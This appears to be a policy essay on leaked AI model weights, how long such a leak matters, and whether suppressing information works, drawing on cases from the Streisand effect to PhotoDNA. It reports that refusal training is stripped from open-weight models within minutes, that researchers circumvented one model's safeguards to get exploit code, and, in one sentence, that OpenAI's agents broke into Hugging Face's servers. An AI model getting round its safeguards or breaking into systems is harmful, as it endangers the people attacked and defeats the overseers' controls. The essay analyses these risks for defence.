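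The snapshot view is some comfort to a company worried about sales, but it should be less comfort to a government worried about attacks, because a model that is no longer the best can still be good enough for an attacker.

### How long the lead lasts

In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It compared them on an index that combines the results of many tests into one score. If open models keep trailing by the same amount, the lead of a leaked model is

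Months of lead = *L* − *a*

where *L* is the lag of open models in months and *a* is the number of months between the model's release and the leak. If the weights leak before release, *a* is negative. If the result is zero or less, people could already download something as good.

| Lag of open models | Leak two months before release | Leak on release | Leak three months after release |
|---|---|---|---|
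| 3 months | 5 months | 3 months | None |
| 4 months | 6 months | 4 months | 1 month |
| 7 months | 9 months | 7 months | 4 months |
| 12 months | 14 months | 12 months | 9 months |

With a four-month lag, a thief gains very little by stealing a three-month-old model, and the most valuable target is a model the company has not yet released.

Four months is an average, and a particular model could keep its lead much longer. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scored 150.0 on Epoch's index. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 148.2 in January 2026, and Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on 20 April. On those scores, leaked GPT-5 weights would have kept some lead over open models for about eight months. The margins of error are several points wide, so nobody can say exactly when the open models caught up.

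Other estimates vary widely. Epoch earlier put the average lag at three months. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management of Open-Weight*, cites another Epoch estimate of six months to a year. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that public tests understate the gap, which is almost twice as large on private ones. If that is true of Epoch's index, the four-month gap would be nearly eight months. The post acknowledges that private tests could exaggerate the gap if the companies hired to run the open models ran them badly, but says the testers took care to avoid this.

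The lag also depends on the skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026, and at about seven months for reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture assembly. According to Zhang, OpenAI found in August 2025 that its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below its leading closed model on a test of practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons. A general index is therefore a poor guide to how long a leaked model would offer a particular dangerous ability that people could not get elsewhere.

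### What happens when others catch up

Suppose models at a certain capability level lead to one serious incident every two months once anyone can download them. If open models are four months behind, a leak on release day starts those incidents four months early and causes about two extra ones. If they are a year behind, it causes about six. Once open models catch up, the leak causes no more extra incidents, but incidents continue at the same rate.

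Removing every leaked copy after that point would therefore prevent very little, since criminals could switch to another model. That is a good reason not to spend much on chasing old copies, but it doesn't make the leaked model safe, because the danger it contributed to remains.

The calculation also depends on somebody eventually releasing an equally dangerous model. That looked less certain by November 2026, when Ding and Anderson reported in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that several Chinese developers were limiting what they gave away. Tencent had reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it, and Moonshot had done something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba had presented the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without releasing the weights. In October, China's commerce ministry had proposed banning exports of AI tools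 that could attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. The draft could also restrict the overseas use of language models that officials considered "world-leading".

If such restraint lasts, fewer people will have dangerous models, but a single leak will matter more. A leaked model with strong hacking abilities could remain better at hacking than open models for years, even if they overtook it at mathematics or translation.

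### Safeguards on downloaded copies

A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, and leaked weights retain that training, but it is easy to remove. In May 2026 the Financial Times removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes without specialist hardware, according to its report, reprinted in The Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026). The newspaper and Alice, an AI safety group, also tested altered models from Meta and Google, and the models answered prompts about biological weapons and malware.

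The result extends beyond Llama. Engineers at the University of Waterloo and the research group FAR.AI defeated the built-in safeguards of all 21 popular open-weight models they tested, according to the university's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale for* (2026). The models' developers had published the weights on purpose, but a thief could alter stolen weights in the same way.

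Many people who want an altered model can download one that someone else has made. At the end of May 2026, Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 models whose ability to refuse had been reduced or removed, up from about 600 in 2024, according to Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026). A later report, CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, found more than 8,000 under the usual search term.

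These counts show that the models are easy to find, but they don't measure harm. Several listings may be versions of the same model, and many may have few users. Still, with so many listings, removing them one at a time looks hopeless. Even if Meta did persuade the Heretic project to take down its altered Llama models, as the unconfirmed report claimed, thousands of others remained on Hugging Face.

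People also alter models for ordinary reasons. Nous Research, a Texas company, retrained one of Alibaba's Qwen models to reduce answers that followed the Chinese government's line. Cybernews' *Americans re-educated Alibaba’s AI to say things China usually censors* reported that such answers fell from 22% to 1% in Nous's own tests, and that the model kept its ability to carry out tasks. Nous called the cost of the extra training "insignificant" compared with the original training. Alibaba had no control over the retraining, and a developer that had built in a refusal to help with weapons would have no control over whether others removed it.

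Weaker safeguards can help defenders. Hugging Face used open-weight models to investigate after OpenAI's agents broke into its servers in July 2026. Safeguards on some closed models had blocked the work because they misclassified it as an attack, CBS News reported.

Altering a model also makes its safety tests less informative. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, point out that a developer tests one particular model, while users may run altered versions of it that would have failed the same tests. Nobody has to test these versions before using them. For this reason, Toh and Jain oppose publishing the weights of the most capable models, though they favour open weights for less capable ones.

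### Removing dangerous knowledge before a leak

If a model has never learned something, there may be no safeguard to remove. Developers can leave dangerous material out of the training data or train a finished model to lose an ability. They would have to do either before the leak.

Removing information from a model probably makes casual misuse harder, but it does not guarantee protection against someone who retrains the model. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) showed that removal does not by itself ensure that retraining will be slow. Its main comparison used models with 6.9 billion weights, far smaller than the leading models, so the size of the effect may differ in larger ones. Developers have no general guarantee, which would have to hold for large models too.

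A company that expects to keep its weights secret also has a commercial reason to leave the knowledge in, because vaccine researchers and network defenders will pay for it. The company can use separate filters to keep other customers from getting it. If the weights leak, whoever obtains them gets the knowledge without the filters.

### The suspension of Fable 5

A developer has far more control over a model it hosts than over one whose weights have leaked. According to Toh and Jain, after a model's release its host can monitor how people use it, limit their use, cut them off, investigate abuse, update the safeguards, or withdraw the model altogether. Anthropic had to do the last of these in June 2026.

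Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to ordinary customers, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Three days later, the company received a US government directive under export control rules. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the company had to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees.

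The company could not reliably check customers' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available. The order was therefore very effective, and its effect was much broader than its wording, since American customers lost access to Fable 5 too.

The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic complied with the suspension but objected that such a narrow finding did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. If so, the suspension kept little from attackers. Anthropic had an interest in saying this, but it named the models it had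 tested, so others with access to the Amazon report could check the claim.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*), and Anthropic restored access the next day. It had meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks the dangerous ones. The company said the classifier stopped the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless programming requests. Because Fable 5 ran on machines that Anthropic or its partners controlled, customers did not have to install anything, unlike the NHS trusts that needed Microsoft's patch.

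If someone had stolen the weights on 11 June, the directive would still have cut off Anthropic's customers, but the thief could have kept using the model. The new classifier would not have stopped the thief, since it is separate from the model and would have run only on the hosted version. Because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shared an underlying model, the thief would also have had much of what Anthropic was reserving for its trusted partners. The only remaining safeguard would have been the refusals trained into the weights, which people have learned to remove.

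### What is left after a leak

The developer's strongest remaining asset is its next model. Most businesses want support, reliable service and a clear right to use what they run, so they have good reasons to pay for a newer version. The developer can also leave a dangerous ability out of that version, as Tencent and Moonshot tried to do with theirs. But releasing a new model doesn't affect leaked copies of the old one. When the film industry revoked a leaked disc key, it stopped working on new discs, whereas leaked weights work as well on new computers as on old ones.

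Large hosting services can make a leaked model harder to find and use. A site such as Hugging Face can remove the copies it knows about, and companies that run models for paying customers can refuse to offer the leaked one. Many would probably cooperate even if the developer's copyright claim were doubtful. Their refusal would matter most to people who want a convenient service, and it would not stop users from sharing copies by torrent, as they did with LLaMA.

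Computing power is a further obstacle for people who want to run a very large model themselves. Even at 4 bits per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up 500 gigabytes, so it would need at least seven chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to hold the weights. Few people own such equipment, so most would have to rent it, and a cloud company that learned what they were doing could close their accounts.

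This obstacle is real but temporary. Cloud companies do not normally inspect every program their customers run, and an altered or compressed copy would not match the original file. A foreign government or a large criminal group could use its own machines. Hardware also gets cheaper, and users find ways to make models smaller, as they did within days of the LLaMA leak. The developer controls none of this directly and must rely on cloud companies and governments.

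The remaining option is to make misuse harder whichever model someone uses. A person who gets a dangerous biological design from an AI model still has to make it, and may need to order DNA from a company. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined a call for US lawmakers to require DNA makers to screen their orders, according to Infobae's *Laboratorio de Ghana hizo que su IA diseñara más de 6.000 posibles* (2026). Screening works equally well against users of hosted, open-weight and stolen models, as long as it recognises the order as dangerous.

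No single check is enough, so RAND, a US research organisation, recommends four layers of protection: restricting access, screening the materials needed for an attack, detecting misuse, and deterring and responding to attacks. A leak defeats the restriction on access and weakens detection, because the developer no longer sees what users ask. Screening and the response to an attack do not depend on who holds the weights. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* describes RAND's plan and a new British AI Biosecurity Lab, with £100 million from the government and commitments of up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic.

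For software, the equivalent is to repair the flaws a model could find, and to do so before attackers have the model. Ding and Anderson reported that Z.ai, a Chinese developer, warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before it published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Anthropic kept its Mythos Preview model out of general release and let selected organisations use it for defensive work. Unlike Z.ai's release, a leak happens on a date the company doesn't choose, so the company has to start this work while it still believes the weights are secure.

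## Whether suppression backfires or buys time

Trying to suppress information sometimes makes it more popular, but the best available comparison, of banned library books, found this effect only for the most frequently banned titles. Evidence from China suggests that most people give up on information when it becomes slightly harder to reach, while the most determined still get it. Suppression is therefore more useful when the harm depends on many people seeing the information than when one capable person could cause it.

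### Why famous failures prove little

The hydrogen-bomb article, *Spycatcher* and the AACS key are famous partly because the attempts to suppress them failed. Successful attempts give people much less to write about, and a completely successful one leaves no trace, so even a long list of failures can't show how often suppression fails.

Suppose companies and governments make 1,000 attempts to suppress information, and 50 backfire. If 90% of the backfires become widely known, but only 2% of the other attempts do, the public hears of 45 backfires and 19 other attempts. About 70% of the attempts the public hears of backfire, although only 5% of all attempts do.

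Anecdotes can still show that backfire happens and how large it can be. *The Streisand Effect and Censorship Backfire* (Jansen and Martin, 2015) reports that the photograph of Barbra Streisand's house had been downloaded only six times before she sued, twice by her lawyers. Within a month of the publicity, the count had passed 420,000. *Inhibition of Publication and Its Results*, a note from October 1877, records that an English book had sold 500 copies before its prosecution and 125,000 since. Neither example has a comparison group, but increases this large are hard to explain without backfire.

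*exploring the streisand effect*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives several reasons why trying to suppress information can draw attention to it. A fight over censorship is interesting regardless of the information, the attempt suggests that the information is worth having, and many people find censorship offensive.

Jansen and Martin recognised the selection problem and looked for censorship that had not caused an outcry. They describe five tactics that powerful organisations use to prevent one: hiding the censorship, discrediting its target, presenting events in a favourable light, referring complaints to official bodies, and intimidating or rewarding the people involved. Streisand could not hide a lawsuit, and her demand for $50 million in damages increased the outrage. By contrast, US authorities denied for about 15 years that the CIA had plotted with the mafia to kill Fidel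 Castro, and dismissed reporters who pursued it as part of a lunatic fringe.

This is a useful account of how censors behave, but it relies on selected cases, so it can't show how often suppression backfires. It is also hard to test, because one can explain any backfire afterwards as a failed tactic. Some cases may have drawn little attention for reasons other than the censors' tactics. Jansen and Martin mention Echelon, an electronic spying system run by the United States and four allies. A New Zealand investigator described it in a 1996 book that reached few readers. Secrecy surely contributed to that, but most books about spying have a small readership anyway.

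### The block on Instagram

China's block on Instagram provides better evidence. The government imposed it on 29 September 2014, three days after mass protests began in Hong Kong. The political scientists William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts studied the aftermath using location-tagged posts, app rankings and page views. They used Hong Kong as a comparison for some results because China's "Great Firewall", which blocks foreign websites on the mainland, does not apply there.

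In their sample, the average number of people posting to Instagram from the mainland each day fell from 6,368 to 3,376. The block therefore removed nearly half of these users and did not cause a Streisand effect. But the other 53% had to use a virtual private network (VPN), which gets around the firewall by routing traffic through a computer abroad. One VPN app rose overnight from 1,229th to sixth in China's iPhone download rankings.

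A VPN that gets someone onto Instagram also gives them access to every other blocked site. New Twitter accounts from the mainland rose by more than 600% on the day China blocked Instagram, even though Twitter had been blocked since 2009. Twitter use in Hong Kong did not jump, so interest in the protests is unlikely to explain the increase. Blocked Chinese-language Wikipedia pages received about 160,000 extra views that day, and readers were soon looking up the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown as well as current events.

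Hobbs and Roberts called this a "gateway effect". Most of the new Twitter users wanted entertainment and came across politics by accident. The study measured access far better than lasting knowledge, but it found one sign of a long-term effect. When the dissident Liu Xiaobo died in 2017, the people discussing him on Twitter included about three times as many users who had joined in the week after the block as expected from earlier sign-up rates.

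They expected gateway effects mainly when a block is sudden, the site has no good substitute and the government rarely punishes evasion. Removing a single leaked file seldom meets the second condition, because few people have a daily habit of using it. The Instagram result is therefore stronger evidence against blocking whole services than against sending takedown notices. Chang, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) found in *COVID-19 Increased Censorship Circumvention and Access to Sensitive Topics in China* that a crisis can also motivate people to evade censorship.

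### Banned books in American libraries

Libraries and schools have banned enough books for researchers to compare famous bans with obscure ones. *Book Bans in American Libraries* (Ananthakrishnan, Basavaraj and colleagues, 2025) compares loans of 468 banned books with loans of 349 books on other subjects that libraries had lent about as often before the bans. The data cover libraries in 38 US states from January 2021 to June 2022.

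Ananthakrishnan and colleagues focused on the 25 books that libraries and schools had banned most often. Average loans of these books rose by 14.9% after the bans, against 0.8% for the comparison books. After adjusting for the season and for differences between states and titles, they estimated that the bans increased loans by about 12% over six months. Loans of the two groups had followed similar trends before the bans, which makes it less likely that the banned books were already becoming more popular.

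For the other 443 books, the estimated effect was close to zero. The increase was concentrated among books by lesser-known authors and books that received a lot of attention on Twitter. Publicity therefore seems to have mattered more than the bans, and most bans attracted little of it.

The data did not show loans at individual libraries, so a ban may have kept a book from pupils at the school that imposed it while increasing the number of readers elsewhere. If the school board only wanted to keep the book from its own pupils, the study doesn't show whether it failed. The books also stayed legal and easy to buy, so the result may not apply to a national ban or a court order.

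A 12% increase can be small in absolute terms. According to George Mason University's *Book bans are not what they seem* (2025), researchers estimate that the banned books sold an extra 90 to 360 copies a month on Amazon. An obscure author would welcome those sales, but they are far fewer than the 420,000 downloads in the Streisand case.

Goncalves, Langrock and colleagues (2024), in *Book bans in political context*, examined bans in the 2021–22 school year. Spoon and Langrock, two members of the team, wrote in *Most U.S. Book Bans Target Children’s Literature Featuring Diverse Characters* that these bans had little effect on Google searches or book sales at state and national level. Earlier slides by Spoon, Langrock and colleagues (2023) reported no evidence of "either backlash or censorship" nationally. These findings fit the near-zero result for the 443 less famous books. A typical ban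 seems to change very little outside the place that imposes it.

### Censorship by inconvenience

In testimony to the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China, Roberts divided Chinese censorship into three methods. Fear means threatening people with punishment, friction means making information harder to reach, and flooding means distracting people with other material. She told the political scientist Henry Farrell that friction includes slowing down websites, deleting posts and rearranging search results. Users may not notice any of this, so they have less reason to be angry than someone who receives a legal threat.

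In her book *Censored*, Roberts compares friction to a tax. It doesn't have to stop everyone, because a little extra time or expense is enough to put most people off. According to the forum thread *Северная Корея и Китай в действии, в РФ*, a 2015 survey in the book found that only 5% of the Chinese city residents questioned had ever got around the firewall. The rest mostly said that they didn't know how or had no reason to, and few mentioned fear. Hobbs and Roberts compared Twitter use before the Instagram block, when Hong Kong had roughly 65 times as many active Twitter users per internet user as the mainland.

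These comparisons can't fully separate friction from lack of interest, since mainland users had popular Chinese alternatives to Twitter. In *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2019) addressed this by removing most of the friction for randomly chosen university students in Beijing, who got free tools for evading the firewall for 18 months while a control group stayed behind it. Their 2018 draft gives the total as 1,800 students, though a later Stanford summary gives about 1,400.

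Giving students free access to a tool for bypassing internet censorship changed little by itself, and nearly half never used it. Fewer than 5% of the students who received no further encouragement used it to read foreign news, according to Stanford SCCEI's summary, *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*

For four months, some students also received newsletters about foreign news sites and then quizzes with small cash prizes. Their time on the Chinese edition of the *New York Times* rose from almost nothing to 5.6 minutes a week, and they kept reading after the prizes stopped. They knew more about censored events, trusted the government less and were more likely to plan to study abroad. Chen and Yang concluded that the students had underestimated the value of foreign news because they had never tried it.

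The information did not spread far. If one student read foreign news and knew about a sensitive event, a roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a question about it correctly. This effect was too small for a few well-informed students to spread the news to the whole university.

This is the strongest study of the group, because the researchers assigned students at random and measured their knowledge as well as their access. But it tested long-running censorship of news that students did not know they were missing. When a leak is already in the headlines, people know that it exists and what to search for. The Open Technology Fund notes that Instagram users could have installed a VPN at any time but did so only when they lost something they wanted. Friction is therefore likely to work best before the public becomes interested, which is also when a legal threat that attracts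 attention can undermine it most.

### Three thousand magazines

The US government had an unusually easy task when it censored *Scientific American* in 1950, because it acted before any finished copies reached subscribers. The April issue was already printing when the Atomic Energy Commission objected to technical passages in Hans Bethe's article on the hydrogen bomb. The magazine stopped the presses and cut the passages, and a commission official supervised the burning of 3,000 finished copies.

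The commission succeeded because all the printed copies were in one place and both the publisher and the author, Bethe, cooperated. Bethe advised the government's weapons programme, so he had his own duty of secrecy. If the commission had acted a week later, it might have had to recover copies from thousands of homes.

The publisher, Gerard Piel, complained publicly, and newspapers reported the burning. The publicity drew far more attention to the article, but readers still got the version without the disputed passages. Suppression can therefore increase attention to information while reducing access to it, so it would be wrong to classify this case as a failure based on the number of news stories. It is less clear whether the suppression protected anything important, since Piel insisted that the passages contained nothing new.

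### The Christchurch video

On 15 March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast part of the attack live on Facebook. Facebook said that fewer than 200 people watched it live and that the original video had about 4,000 views before the company removed it. But someone had already posted a link to a copy on another site.

In the first 24 hours after the 2019 Christchurch mosque shootings, Facebook removed 1.5 million copies of the attacker's video, blocking more than 1.2 million of them during upload. Up to 300,000 therefore appeared on the site, at least briefly. Users had cropped the video, filmed it from a screen or changed it in other ways. Facebook found more than 800 visually distinct versions and shared their digital fingerprints with other large platforms.

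These counts measure the platforms' work but not its success, because they exclude copies that nobody caught and the number of people who watched each copy. Still, blocking about 80% of the known uploads must have greatly reduced how many people came across the video by accident. The platforms wanted to remove it, few users defended it in public, and New Zealand made it a crime to possess or share. Digg's managers had no such support from their users when they tried to delete the AACS key.

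The video of the Christchurch attack remained available on less cooperative sites. In May 2022 a gunman who killed ten people in Buffalo, New York, credited the broadcast with inspiring him. The removals kept a very large number of people from seeing the murders, but they did not keep the video from everyone who might imitate the attack.

### Fingerprints for known abuse images

The same technique has a longer history in the removal of child abuse images. An ordinary file check fails if someone changes a single pixel. In 2009 Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid developed PhotoDNA, which recognises altered copies. In simplified form, it works like this:

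1. A trained analyst confirms that an image is illegal.
2. A program converts it to a standard size in shades of grey, divides it into squares and measures how the brightness changes within each one.
3. The measurements form a fingerprint, which a child protection organisation adds to a shared list.
4. A platform calculates the fingerprint of each new upload and looks for a close match on the list.

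Suppose a fingerprint consists of 64 ones and zeros, and the program accepts two fingerprints as a match if they differ in no more than six places. A resized copy might differ from the original in two places, while an unrelated picture would differ in about 32. A higher limit catches more altered copies but flags more unrelated pictures. On a service that checks a billion images a day, an error rate of one in a million would produce 1,000 false alarms daily.

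Matching is valuable because the same images keep reappearing. Facebook examined the child exploitation material it reported in October and November 2020 and found that more than 90% was identical or visually similar to material it had reported before, and that copies of six videos made up more than half of the two months' total.

Almost everyone agrees that this material should be removed, and possessing it is a crime in most countries. A platform can therefore check every upload without arguing about each removal, and it needs only the list of fingerprints, not the images. But people disagree about how far the checking should go. In 2021 Apple proposed checking photographs on customers' phones before they reached its servers. Security researchers and civil liberties groups objected that governments could use the same system to look for other material, and Apple later abandoned the plan.

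Fingerprint matching can't detect a newly made image, and a platform can't check messages it can't decrypt. The method also works much better for pictures than for secrets. The harm of an abuse image comes from people seeing that image, so removing close copies removes much of the harm. But someone sharing a bomb design can redraw the diagram or explain it in other words, and the new version will be just as useful.

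### What delay is worth

Some information loses its value quickly. A film earns much of its money soon after release, and a government facing street protests may care mainly about the next few days. Hobbs and Roberts thought the Instagram block could have made sense for China if it slowed the spread of pictures of police using tear gas, even though it later gave millions of people access to other blocked sites.

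In other cases, delay helps only if someone uses the time. The Afghan superinjunction gave the British government time to move some people out of danger, but it would have done little for those people if nobody had organised the flights. Suppose that protection takes 90 days to put in place and an attacker would get the information after 10. Keeping it secret for another 30 days cuts the period of exposure from 80 days to 50. If attacks happen at a steady rate, this prevents more than a third of them. If the danger is a single catastrophic attack, the extra secrecy may only postpone it.

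A danger that needs many users falls roughly in line with the size of the audience. If 90% fewer people can easily find a pirated film, the studio may avoid most of its losses. The calculation is different if one person can do all the damage. Suppose that *N* people find the information and that each has a probability *q* of being both able and willing to misuse it. Then

P(at least one dangerous user) = 1 − (1 − *q*)ᴺ

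If *q* is one in 100,000 and a million people would have found the information without any removals, the results are:

| Reduction in audience | People who find it | Expected dangerous users | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000,000 | 10 | Over 99.99% |
| 90% | 100,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 99% | 10,000 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 0.01 | 1% |

A 90% reduction would be a great success for a film studio, but it would still leave a better-than-even chance that a dangerous person gets the information. These figures also understate the risk, because they don't account for a dangerous person being more persistent than a casual reader.

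Friction can still help against dangerous people if they don't know what to look for, or if they are less competent than those in the model. The Buffalo gunman lacked the resources of a foreign intelligence service, and a platform might have made a difference by keeping the video from him. But an authority that fears one capable user can't count a smaller audience as success. It needs to act while it still knows who has every copy, as the Atomic Energy Commission did in 1950, or use the delay to make the information less dangerous.
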